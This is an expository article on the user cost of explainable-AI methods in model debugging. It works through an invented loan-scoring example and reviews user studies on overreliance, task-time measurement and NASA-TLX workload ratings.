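# The time and effort cost of using explanations to debug models

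## What does it cost to use an explanation?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the area of machine-learning research that tries to show people why a model gave a particular output, or how the model works in general. An explanation method is a procedure that produces such an account. People can use these accounts to debug a model, which means noticing that it is faulty, finding the cause, correcting it and checking the correction. An explanation helps only once somebody has read it, worked out what it implies and acted on it. The user cost of an explanation is the time and mental effort this takes.

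### Forms of explanation

The common forms of explanation leave different amounts of work to the reader, and a small invented classifier makes this visible. Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a model that has four inputs: monthly income and existing debt (both in thousands of euros), years in the current job, and the channel, which is 1 for an application by phone and 0 for one made online. The model computes

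score = 2 × income − debt + 0.5 × years − 3 × phone − 1

and approves the loan when the score is above zero. The phone term is a fault. Most phone applicants in the training data came through a single sales campaign that attracted unusually risky borrowers, and training turned that accident into a penalty for everybody who phones. Now an applicant with an income of 3, a debt of 4 and two years in her job applies by phone. Her score is 6 − 4 + 1 − 3 − 1 = −1, and the model declines her. A real model may have millions of parameters and no formula that a person could read, which is why a developer would turn to an explanation method at all.

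A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the output. Many attribution methods estimate the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the change in the output when one input joins a combination of the others, averaged over all possible combinations. For a model as simple as the bank's, with inputs that vary independently, an input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. If the average applicant has an income of 3, a debt of 3 and four years in the job, and one in five applicants phones, the average score is 3.4. The attribution for the declined applicant is then 0 for income, −1 for debt, −1 for years and −2.4 for the phone, which together account for the drop from 3.4 to −1. For an image, the scores form a heatmap over the pixels.

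An explanation by similar examples shows past cases that resemble the one in question, say three earlier applicants with comparable income and debt whom the model also declined. The reader has to spot that all three phoned. A rule replaces the model, at least for some region of the inputs, with conditions: if the application came by phone, income is at most 3, debt is above 3.5 and the applicant has spent less than three years in the job, the model declines. (This rule holds without exception for the bank's formula. For a complicated model a rule is usually an approximation.)

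A counterfactual gives a small change to the input that would change the output. The model would have approved the same application online, with a score of 2. It would also have approved it by phone with a debt below 3. Both counterfactuals are true. A method searches for the nearest input with a different output, so which one it returns depends on how it measures the distance between two applications. The counterfactual about the phone exposes the fault at once, but the one about debt looks like prudent lending. A developer who sees only the second will probably not investigate further.

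Explanations can also take other forms. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose ways of scoring explanations and sorted explanations into five types. They count counterfactuals as examples and add natural-language explanations and concept explanations, which use higher-level properties, such as a visual pattern, instead of single inputs.

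### What each step of debugging costs

Before the developer at the bank can use the explanation tool, she has to learn what a negative score means, which average it refers to, and whether scores for two applicants are comparable. She does this once, and later uses can make up the time. A tool that takes an hour to learn and saves a minute per case breaks even after sixty cases. Someone who debugs a model twice a year may never break even, and may have forgotten half of what they learned by the second time.

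At the noticing stage, most of the time and effort goes into reading, which grows with the number of explanations. The developer does not yet know whether anything is wrong, so she reads explanations for a sample of outputs, most of them unremarkable. Reading forty explanations at ninety seconds each takes an hour, even if the model has no fault.

Finding the cause takes extra work because the developer also has to decide what an explanation implies. The score of −2.4 for the phone could point to a fault, or phone applicants could really be riskier. The attribution doesn't show which is true, so the developer has to check the training data or ask a colleague who remembers the campaign.

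The developer then has to fix the fault, which she can do by dropping the phone input and retraining, collecting more phone applications, or giving the campaign's records less weight. An attribution shows where the fault is but not how to fix it, so the fix can easily take longer than reading the explanations. To check the fix, she has to read a new set of explanations for the retrained model and make sure that the model has not got worse elsewhere. If the model also takes application dates as input, it may use them to identify the campaign's records, and she will have to start again.

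A false lead can add time and effort at any of these steps. Dembinsky and colleagues note that people cannot confidently tell whether an unexpected explanation comes from a flawed model or a flawed explanation method. A failed method can produce a strange heatmap for a sound model, but it can also produce a sensible-looking heatmap for a flawed model and so increase trust in it. They also note that different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same output, so the developer has to read both and choose between them. If she chooses wrongly and spends an afternoon cleaning the debt records, that afternoon is part of the explanation's user cost, although timing only her reading would miss it.

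### User cost and computing cost

Dembinsky and colleagues adopt an earlier handbook's account of explaining a model, in which a method generates information about the model and a person then interprets it. Running the method has a computing cost in machine time, memory or money, while interpreting the result and acting on it has a user cost.

Explanations can take considerable computation. An exact Shapley value for a model with M inputs takes 2^M evaluations of the model, which is 16 for the bank's four inputs and 8,192 for thirteen. Practical methods therefore run only a sample of these evaluations. Chuang and colleagues report that SHAP, a widely used attribution method built on Shapley values, still takes around 27 seconds to explain one image of 32 by 32 pixels. On a table of census records with thirteen inputs, SHAP with 4,000 sampled permutations needed 0.99 seconds per case. CoRTX,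 which trains a neural network to output the scores directly, needed 0.00015 seconds. It was about 6,600 times faster, but its error was about three times as large.

However long the computation takes, the user gets thirteen scores, which take the same time to read. An explanation can also be quick to compute but slow to read. For a linear model with a thousand inputs, the attribution takes about one multiplication per input but produces a list of a thousand numbers. Computing time takes up a person's time only when they have to wait for the result. A developer who requests SHAP explanations for a hundred small images one at a time, at 27 seconds each, waits 45 minutes unless she lets the job run overnight.

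In the literature, "efficiency" often refers to the time needed to compute an explanation rather than the time a person needs to understand it. Chuang and colleagues call a method efficient when it computes explanations quickly. The review by Dembinsky and colleagues lists seven properties of a good explanation, including Efficiency, which covers the time to compute an explanation and the range of models to which the method applies. Its only metric is execution time, which they trace to 34 publications. They place ease and speed of understanding under a different property, Parsimony, where the most widely used metric is the size of the explanation (51 publications). A method can therefore count as efficient in this scheme even if a developer needs ten minutes to understand each explanation.

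The review omits user time by design, because it covers only metrics that need no human participants. It also states that such scores cannot replace assessments with people. Still, readers should assume that "efficient" in a paper on explanation methods refers to computation unless the paper shows otherwise.

### What efficiency means for the user

Usability research has long defined efficiency with the user in mind. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, defines efficiency as "resources used in relation to the results achieved", and lists time, human effort, costs and materials as typical resources. It defines effectiveness separately, as the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve their goals. The 1998 edition related resources to accuracy and completeness, while the 2018 edition, which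 ISO confirmed in 2023, relates them to results in general.

Under this definition, the time spent debugging measures efficiency only when it is paired with a result. Ten minutes is good if the developer found the phone fault and poor if she found nothing. ISO also treats usability, which includes efficiency, as an outcome of use by specified users with specified goals in a specified context, so the same attribution can be efficient for the person who built the loan model and inefficient for an auditor who sees it for the first time.

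The other source is work on recommender systems, which suggest films, books or products. *A Survey of Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2007) identified seven possible advantages of explaining a recommendation. *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2012) lists seven aims: transparency, scrutability (users can tell the system that it is wrong), trust, effectiveness, persuasiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Efficiency means helping users make decisions faster, and effectiveness means helping them make good ones. Tintarev (2023) gave the same definitions in a lecture.

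This idea is narrower than ISO's because it concerns only speed. An explanation that led people quickly to a film they then disliked would be efficient but not effective. Tintarev and Masthoff recognise that these aims can conflict. An explanation that mentions many features slows the decision, although some users may need those features to choose well. They also criticise an earlier evaluation of a restaurant recommender for counting how often users found the first suggestion acceptable, because this reflects how fast people can decide but is a poor measure of how good the decision is. In their own studies with films and cameras, explanations tailored to the user's interests made decisions worse, though the explanations may have pleased users more.

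Debugging needs ISO's definition of efficiency, the results achieved relative to the resources used, but with only the user's time and effort counted as resources. Researchers have proposed several formulas for combining results with time and effort, and the choice of formula affects which explanation ranks as more efficient.

### Cognitive load

Using an explanation takes time, and it also imposes a less visible cognitive load, the demand a task makes on a person's limited working memory and attention. Cognitive load theory, which grew out of research on learning, separates intrinsic load, which depends on how many elements a person must consider together, from extraneous load, which comes from ambiguous or awkward presentation. *A Cognitive Load Theory (CLT) Analysis of Machine Learning Explainability, Transparency, Interpretability* (2024) applies the theory to explanation methods and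 cites an estimate that working memory may handle as few as two or three new interacting elements at once. The bank's rule has four conditions that must all hold, so by that estimate it could be too much for a newcomer. It is less demanding for a loan officer who thinks of "short tenure and high debt" as a single familiar pattern. The load therefore depends on the reader, and detail that a novice needs can be redundant for an expert. When the load gets too high, some people give up, and others focus on whatever fits what they already believed.

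The same paper works through a model that predicts depression from the way people walk. The model has only three layers and looks transparent. In a diagram of a single component, the labels are hard to read at full view. Enlarging the diagram makes them legible but splits the reader's attention over several partial views, and one variable, walking speed, appears many times with different intervals. The analysis is theoretical and did not measure anyone's mental load, but it shows how a transparent model can still be tiring to inspect. Studies usually record mental effort, the load a person reports having felt, most often on a rating scale.

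### Simplified tasks and real work

Whether a study can detect any of these costs depends on its design. Dembinsky and colleagues adopt a distinction from Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 work on evaluating interpretability. In functionality-grounded evaluation, a program scores the explanation, while in human-grounded evaluation, laypeople or experts work with it or judge it. Only human-grounded evaluation can directly measure the time and effort users spend.

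Studies with people also differ in how closely the task resembles real work. In a simplified task, a participant might see the declined applicant's four values with their attributions and predict what the model would decide if she had applied online. The researchers know the right answer, and hundreds of people can do the same task, which makes small differences in time measurable. The task includes reading the explanation and a little of the deciding, but not acting on it. It also leaves out most of the time and effort that a false lead would waste, because a wrong answer ends the question.

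Studying real work, such as the bank's own developer debugging her model to a deadline, captures all the time and effort involved, including retraining and wasted afternoons. But there are few such developers, every fault is different, and times vary so much between cases that a modest benefit from an explanation is hard to detect. Some studies take a middle course and ask practitioners to find a fault that the researchers planted. This keeps much of the realism, but participants know there is something to find, which removes much of the effort of noticing a fault. A saving of twenty seconds per question in a simplified task may be real but negligible in a job where retraining takes three hours.

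## Why count the cost if the user reaches the right answer?

It is worth recording how much time and effort the developer at the bank spends finding and correcting the phone fault, even though the model ends up sound whether she takes ten minutes or a day. People can make up for a poor explanation by working longer, they stop reading explanations that take too much effort, and the time they spend on one fault leaves less for the others.

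### Equal accuracy, unequal work

Suppose two developers investigate why the model declined the applicant. One gets the counterfactual about the phone, asks a colleague about phone applications and knows the cause after five minutes. The other gets the three similar applicants. He compares them column by column, spends a while on the theory that the model penalises short job tenure, and notices after 25 minutes that all three applied by phone. Both name the right cause, so a study that recorded only their answers would rate the two forms of explanation as equally good.

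Two methods are most likely to tie on accuracy when people care about the result and can take as long as they like. Consistent with this, experiments that varied the complexity of explanations found that complexity raised response times more than errors. If the developer who had to compare applicants had been limited to ten minutes, he would have had no answer, and the weakness of his explanation would have shown up as lower accuracy. Because people can take longer to avoid errors or accept more errors to finish sooner (the speed–accuracy trade-off), a researcher who records only accuracy, or only time, can miss a real difference between two methods.

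Time can serve as a tie-breaker between two methods only if they are equally accurate. If nine of twelve people find a model's fault with one method and ten of twelve with another, the difference is not statistically significant, but a study that small cannot rule out a large gap. The study has to be big enough to exclude any gap in accuracy that would matter.

### Explanations that people skip

People who could work longer may decide it isn't worth the effort. This concern goes back to expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, introduced computer-generated explanations to artificial intelligence. By 1996, when Dhaliwal and Benbasat published *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, researchers took it for granted that expert systems should explain themselves.

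*Explanations from Intelligent Systems* (Gregor and Benbasat, 1999) reviewed the empirical studies and found that well-designed explanations improved people's performance and learning, but users appeared to ignore an explanation if getting it took "too much" effort. Gregor and Benbasat therefore recommended making explanations specific to the case at hand, and either showing them automatically where this does not get in the way or putting them behind a link. They also concluded that users want an explanation when something looks wrong, when they wish to learn, or when they lack specific knowledge that the task requires. A developer who has seen a puzzling refusal therefore has much more reason to open the explanation than one reading through forty ordinary outputs, even though one of those outputs may contain the fault.

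Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, studied everyday systems in which a mistake does the user little harm. In interviews, 21 people tended to think the expected benefit of viewing an explanation didn't justify the effort, and people could sometimes understand a system without one. Another 14 people kept a diary for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries. That percentage shouldn't be applied to debugging, where a mistake can do far more harm. But a developer also has to decide whether an explanation is worth opening before she knows what is in it.

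### The cost-benefit account

Gregor and Benbasat considered the effort of getting an explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) examines the effort of using an explanation to check an AI's answer. It focuses on overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Most earlier studies had found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, and some researchers attributed this to cognitive biases or misplaced trust.

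Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice. A person who receives an answer from an AI can solve the task alone, check the answer, or simply rely on it. Relying on it takes almost no effort but lets the AI's mistakes through. People weigh effort and time against what a correct answer is worth to them, often without being aware of it. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking clearly easier or faster. That would explain many of the earlier failures, because reading an AI's written argument about a passage takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

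To test the idea, they asked online participants which of four exits led out of a maze. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. After practice rounds with feedback, participants solved 30 easy and medium mazes or 15 hard ones without feedback.

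The table gives the results of the first four studies. Each difference shows how much more overreliance there was in the condition named first. The values are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points, so whether the 95% interval excludes zero matters most.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Difference in overreliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Medium v easy mazes, suggestion only | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
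| | | Suggestion only v highlighted path, easy mazes | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| | | Same, medium mazes | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| | | Same, hard mazes | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| 2 | 340 (170 new) | Written directions v highlighted path, medium mazes | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| | | Same, hard mazes | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| 3 | 286 (31 new) | Suggestion only v path that stops at the wall, hard mazes | 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36) |
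| | | Suggestion only v path that turns blue at the wall, hard mazes | 41.7 (5.1 to 153.8) |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent v 50 cents per correct maze, hard mazes | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
| | | Suggestion only v highlighted path, hard mazes | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |

People accepted more wrong suggestions as the mazes got harder. The highlighted path made no notable difference in easy mazes, where checking takes little work. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in medium mazes, but the evidence did not support this. In hard mazes it reduced overreliance, and accuracy also rose in an exploratory analysis.

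The written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) described the same path as the highlighting, but readers had to trace it themselves. An exploratory comparison found that people who got these directions relied on the AI as much as people who got no explanation. So an explanation can be correct and complete and still make no difference because it takes too much work to use. By contrast, none of the 15 people who saw the path turn blue at the wall accepted a wrong suggestion. That result covers only about 45 decisions, and because none of them were errors, the statistical model could not reliably estimate the size of the effect. A larger bonus for correct answers also made people more careful, with or without an explanation.

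The fifth study measured the value of an explanation by how many credits 76 participants would give up for it. They chose five times between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for less, starting at 50. The offer rose when they turned the explanation down and fell when they took it, until it settled near the point where they had no preference. A highlighted path was worth about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones. In medium mazes, it was also worth about 19 credits more than written directions. Participants did give up money to avoid effort, although the amounts were tiny, with 19 credits worth just under two cents.

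This account can explain almost any failure after the fact, because one can always say that the explanation did not save enough effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues said something like this about the medium mazes. They had also stopped two earlier studies, which used questions about either one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia text, when no large effect appeared. They concluded that five paragraphs were still too easy, partly because at least 7 of 17 participants in one study and 17 of 57 in the other reported skimming or searching the text. They may well be right, but a proper test would directly measure the effort of checking, and they do not list task time among their measures.

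The maze explanations were also unusually easy to check, because a path through a wall is plainly wrong, whereas a score of −2.4 for the phone is not obviously right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that Shapley-based explanations give only a rough idea of how a model works and may not reveal whether its output is correct. The benefit for debugging could therefore be smaller than in the mazes.

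### Minutes taken from the next fault

Debugging time is limited, so the time an explanation takes matters even when it always leads to the right cause. Suppose the bank's developer has a long list of suspicious outputs, each with a different cause. She finds a cause in 40 minutes with one method and in 60 minutes with another. In an eight-hour day, she finds twelve causes with the faster method and eight with the slower one. She is right every time with both methods, but the slower one leaves four more faults in the model.

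The advantage shrinks once the rest of the work is included. If fixing each fault and checking the fix takes another two hours of her time, she deals with three faults a day instead of two and two-thirds. The faster method then gets her 12.5% more done, down from 50%. If she has only one fault to find and no deadline, the twenty minutes saved hardly matter.

Evidence from practice is indirect. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who had no time to read feature-based explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. The study shows that time pressure can stop people from reading explanations, but the clinicians were using a model, not debugging one, so it does not show that quicker explanations lead to more corrected faults. A direct test would be to give developers a model with several planted faults and a fixed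 amount of time, and count how many faults they correct.

### When slower is better

People sometimes need time to think, so the time they spend is not always a loss. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested interfaces that push people to think before they accept an AI's suggestion. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient to remove in 75% of cases. It suggested replacements and explained each by giving its estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity.

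Two designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them added a note when the AI was uncertain. The three "forcing" designs made people click to see the suggestion, decide on their own first, or wait 30 seconds. Another condition had no AI.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
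| Same, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Made the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Same, when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I found this task difficult" (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "I trust this AI's suggestions" (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

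When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs found the right ingredient more than three times as often as people who saw the explanation at once. People without any AI did better still. The two kinds of AI interface performed equally well across all meals, so the forcing designs must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. By a rough calculation from the averages, accuracy on those meals was about 67% with the forcing designs and 72% with the others.

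Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people are less accepting of designs that reduce overreliance, but of the four ratings, only complexity differed significantly between the forcing designs and the simple explanations. They infer the trade-off with trust and preference from correlations, in which people who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Participants also did not rate the task as more difficult with the forcing designs. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thought made the best replacement more often with the forcing designs (11% against 2%), while the rise for other people, from 3% to 6%, was not significant.

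These results show that a quicker interface can be worse at helping people catch errors, which is what a developer needs to do. But a slower interface isn't always better. The written maze directions also took more effort to use, and they led to more overreliance than the highlighted path. Extra time helps when people spend it judging the model's output rather than deciphering the explanation. Total time doesn't show how people spent it, so researchers also need to measure how well people did when the model was wrong.

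Even among interfaces that make people think, time and effort can be a reason to prefer one over another. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between their three forcing designs, yet one of them added a 30-second wait to every question, or six and a half minutes over a block of 13. They don't list task time among their measures, so we can't tell which design achieved the improvement in the least time. If a larger study confirmed that the designs work equally well, the fixed wait would be hard to justify for a developer who reads hundreds of outputs.

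### Fast acceptance and costly errors

A short task time can also mean that somebody accepted the output without checking it. In the maze studies, a person who accepted every suggestion would have been right 80% of the time with almost no effort, while people who solved the mazes themselves in the pilot studies were right 83.5% of the time. Blind acceptance would therefore look very efficient if only average accuracy and time were compared, even though a developer who accepts every output finds no faults.

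An explanation method can save time by letting people skip the work of checking a model's outputs. Researchers can guard against this by reporting accuracy and time separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. A time saving should count only if people still catch as many wrong outputs.

The case for ignoring users' time and effort is strongest where an error could do serious harm. If a missed fault could lead to a wrong drug dose, another hour of checking is worthwhile, and a faster method that misses more faults is a poor choice. The time an explanation takes can still affect safety here, because a thorough explanation prevents no errors if clinicians have no time to read it. High stakes may make people more willing to put in the effort, as the 50-cent bonus did, but Vasconcelos and colleagues say they do not know whether their findings extend to such settings.

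### When cost should decide

The right balance also depends on what people use the explanation for. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 lay people with investment experience, who rated twelve qualities of an explanation from 1 to 5, separately for different uses. Only specialists with experience of developing models rated explanations for improving a model, which includes debugging. They rated faithfulness (whether the explanation reflects how the model works) highest at 4.61, followed by stability (whether similar cases get similar explanations) at 4.27. Ease of understanding, which the survey defined partly as taking less time to understand, came fifth at 3.94.

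Ease of understanding still matters despite ranking fifth, since its score of 3.94 is slightly above the specialists' average of 3.89 for that quality across all uses. They rated it higher, at 4.20, for assessing what a model can do, and lower, at 3.49, for auditing a model. In their comments, participants often linked ease of understanding to efficiency, or to users who would not want to spare the time or effort. By the same logic, ease should matter more to a developer when she is skimming many outputs for signs of trouble than when she is tracing a particular fault. However, the survey records the opinions of a small group, and Liao and colleagues caution that behaviour in real use may differ.

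If two explanation methods are equally faithful to the model and people find and correct the same faults with both, developers should choose the one that takes less time and effort. This matters especially when they use a method daily or have more faults than they have time to fix. A method can even be unusable if its explanations take so much effort that people stop reading them.

When a missed fault could do serious harm, people should use the method that helps them catch more faults, and the time it takes should be reported only so that they can set aside enough. The same applies to a rare audit with no pressing deadline. In less clear-cut cases, the choice depends on how many extra minutes a team would spend to catch one more fault.

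## How are time and mental effort measured?

Task time runs from when a task appears until the person submits an answer or a correction, and software can log it automatically. However, two researchers studying the same explanation can report quite different times if they start the clock at different points, treat wrong answers differently or give different instructions about speed. Mental effort is harder to measure because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers can ask people to rate it, or infer it from behaviour or from signals such as pupil size.

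### Starting and stopping the clock

Suppose the bank's developer requests an attribution for the declined applicant, waits 27 seconds for the result, reads it for 90 seconds, spends ten minutes checking the training data and then writes down her diagnosis. Her time is 90 seconds if researchers count only the reading, and about twelve minutes if they count everything. Reading time is useful for comparing two ways of drawing the same attribution. To compare debugging methods, researchers need the total time, because an explanation that people read quickly may leave them with more to check. They can get both measures by logging the time each step takes. They should log the wait separately, because it depends on the speed of the computer rather than the clarity of the explanation.

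In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) timed eight professionals who analyse overnight sleep recordings. The professionals looked for arousals, or brief disturbances of sleep, with help from an AI that highlighted likely ones. In some phases they saw only the highlights, and in others they also saw explanations, including the AI's confidence at each moment and a chart of the signals that had contributed most. They had the AI's help either from the start or only for a review, after going through the recording alone.

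| Median time | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI's help from the start | 18 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Scoring alone, then review with the AI | 38 minutes | 66 minutes |

Kraft and colleagues attribute the longer times in the bottom row to a second pass through the recording, which suggests that the times include both passes. If so, the explanations could affect only the second pass, and the totals understate how much they slowed it proportionally. For example, if scoring the recording in the first pass took 25 minutes, reviewing it in the second took about 13 minutes without explanations and 41 with them.

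The extra time helped only in the review. There, the scorers' agreement with the clinic's original annotations, measured relative to the AI's own performance on each recording, was about 30% higher with explanations than without. When the AI helped from the start, the difference was small and not significant. Using the clinic's annotations as the standard also favors the AI, because it had learned from annotations made there. The AI's help in the review brought no improvement when measured against a consensus that included the participants' own unaided scoring.

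Each of the four conditions used a different patient's recording, and every scorer saw the same recording in the same condition. The extra time caused by a difficult recording therefore can't be distinguished from extra time caused by an explanation. The number of highlights probably did not make the recordings with explanations slower to score, since over the whole night the AI marked slightly fewer events in them (254 and 331) than in those without (263 and 391). But some events are harder to judge than others. Rotating the recordings among the conditions would have separated the effect of the recording from the effect of the explanation.

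Practice can also affect how long people take to use explanations. Kraft and colleagues noticed that scorers sped up once they were familiar with the explanations, and some ended up taking about as long with them as without. They suggest that the gap could close with experience, but they did not test this, and one total time per phase can't show whether it does. Recording the time for each event, in the order people handled them, would show whether the fiftieth explanation still took as long as the fifth.

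### Instructions and pay

The study required the sleep scorers to engage with the explanations, so their 36 minutes measure how long it takes to use the explanations properly. A scorer at work, with a queue of patients, could ignore most of the explanations. Timing scorers who could decide when to look at them would give a more relevant figure for a hospital planning its staffing.

Online participants usually have an incentive to rush, because they tend to receive a fixed fee and earn more per hour if they finish sooner. A short task time may therefore reflect rushing as much as a clear explanation. A bonus for correct answers counteracts this incentive, as it did in the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

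Because of the speed–accuracy trade-off, instructions about speed can make a difference between two explanations appear in accuracy instead of task time. Researchers therefore have to give all participants the same instructions and the same time limit, if there is one, and report both.

### Wrong answers and unfinished tasks

Many researchers calculate average times from correct answers only, because a wrong answer might be a quick guess. This is reasonable when nearly everyone succeeds, but it can reverse the result when many people fail. Suppose ten developers use one method and all find the phone fault in 30 minutes. Ten others use a second method, and five find the fault in 20 minutes while the rest are still searching when the session ends after an hour. Among developers who succeeded, the second group is ten minutes faster. Across all developers, the second group spent an average of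 40 minutes each, and only half of them found the fault. Even 40 minutes is too low, because the five who failed would have needed more than an hour. A graph of the share of people who have found the fault by each minute avoids this problem, since it includes everyone and doesn't require guessing when the others would have finished.

Counting attempts raises the same difficulty. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (2025), Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues asked 213 online participants to correct the settings of an imaginary egg-cooking machine. An AI suggested six settings, some of them slightly wrong, and participants had up to five attempts to produce a soft-boiled egg. They cooked three eggs with the suggestions alone and three with an added explanation of which settings to change, given as a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text. The rules and the text also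 gave a range for each of these settings. Participants succeeded with 29% of eggs without an explanation and 54% with one, with no significant difference between the formats.

Chakraborty and colleagues counted the attempts needed for success, on a scale from 0 to 4, but did not record task time. The average fell from 2.39 without explanations to between 1.47 and 1.72 with them. These averages must leave out most of the failures, because 71% of eggs failed in the first block, and counting each failure as a 4 would give an average of at least 2.8. The averages probably understate how many attempts the explanations saved, since people used all five attempts on a failed egg and failed more often without an explanation.

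### Skewed times and outliers

Task times are rarely distributed symmetrically, because they can't fall below zero but can run very long when a developer gets stuck. If five developers take 10, 12, 14, 15 and 90 minutes, the mean is 28 minutes, although four of them finished in 15 or less. The median is 14. Many researchers analyse the logarithm of each time instead, which reduces the influence of the long ones. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, here just under 19 minutes. The median is the best guide to what a typical developer can expect. A manager who has to pay for all five developers' time needs the mean, because multiplying it by the number of developers gives the total, here 141 minutes.

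The 90 minutes may include a lunch break, or they may have been spent on a false lead like the one that led the bank's developer to clean the debt records. Researchers should exclude a lunch break but count a false lead, and they can often use activity logs to tell the two apart. Before they see the data, they should also set the rule for excluding times, so that they can't pick one that favours their method.

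Very short times need the same care, because an automatic filter might discard a real one as an error. One sleep scorer, who had AI help without explanations from the start, finished in 5 minutes, against a median of 18, by looking only at the events the AI had highlighted and skipping the rest of the recording. This scorer's arousal count was the most accurate of the eight in that condition, because the AI happened to do well on that recording. But the scorer saved time by not checking for arousals the AI had missed, so any such arousals would have gone unnoticed.

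In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) used software to record how long 128 online participants spent on each page showing an explanation chart, and analysed the logarithms of these times. Each participant saw seven charts twice, once alone and once with an explanation of the chart written by a large language model, and half saw the version with text first. Participants spent 5.3% longer on pages with the text, but the 95% interval ran from about 1% shorter to 12% longer, so the difference could be due to chance.

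The added text increased page time very little, considering how long it takes to read. The example that Truss and colleagues print, for a chart of a faulty circuit board, has about 200 words, which take 50 seconds to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. Those 50 seconds would be a 5.3% increase only if people spent about a quarter of an hour on the page without the text. Most of them must have skimmed the text, or read it instead of studying the chart. We can't tell which from the page time, and only the second would be a real saving.

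Inattentive participants may also have narrowed the time gap, since people who click straight through spend little time on either version. Of the 128 participants, 53 failed at least one of three attention and honesty checks. Truss and colleagues kept them in the main analysis, as they had announced in advance, and found similar gains in self-rated understanding and trust among the other 75. Participants rated how well they understood the model but were not tested on it, so the time they spent cannot be compared with how accurately they understood it.

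### The NASA-TLX questionnaire

The most common way to measure effort is to ask about it after the task. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, has six scales:

- mental demand: how much thinking, deciding or searching the task required
- physical demand
- temporal demand: how rushed the person felt
- performance: how successful they think they were
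- effort: how hard they had to work for that result
- frustration

Each scale originally ran from 0 to 100 in steps of five. For performance, 0 means complete success and 100 means failure, so a higher score means more workload on every scale.

In the original scoring, people also compare the scales in pairs and choose the one that contributed more to their workload. Six scales make 15 pairs, and a scale's weight is the number of times the person chose it. Many researchers skip this step and take a plain average, known as the raw TLX. The choice of scoring matters for desk work because physical demand gets a sixth of the weight in the raw score, although reading an explanation involves hardly any. Suppose the bank's developer rates mental demand at 70, physical demand at 5, temporal demand at 40, performance at 30, effort at 60 and frustration at 50. Her raw score is 42.5. If she chose mental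 demand five times, effort four times, frustration three times, temporal demand twice, performance once and physical demand never, her weighted score is 56.7.

Chakraborty and colleagues used a version with seven-point scales and converted the answers to scores out of 100. The bottom row of the table is recalculated from their averages.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 64.8 | 58.6 |
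| Physical demand | 22.1 | 22.5 |
| Temporal demand | 31.0 | 29.5 |
| Performance | 37.4 | 54.4 |
| Effort | 64.3 | 57.7 |
| Frustration | 49.3 | 41.6 |
| Raw TLX, as published | 44.8 | 44.1 |
| Raw TLX, performance reversed | 49.0 | 42.6 |

Mental demand and effort fell significantly, but the published raw workload score fell by only 0.7 points, and Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that explanations did not increase the overall load. They interpret the higher performance score as people feeling more successful, which fits the rise in perfect eggs. If so, a higher performance score means less workload, and they should have reversed it before averaging. The published score matches a plain average without the reversal, so the improvement in performance cancelled out the improvements elsewhere. With performance reversed, the raw score falls by 6.4 points, but the averages are not enough to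 test whether that fall is significant.

Some of the drop may come from practice. Participants always cooked without explanations first, so they had already used the machine on a training egg and three others before they saw an explanation. Chakraborty and colleagues used different eggs to limit learning, but people could still get used to the sliders and the feedback. If half the participants had started with the explanations, the analysis could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the explanations.

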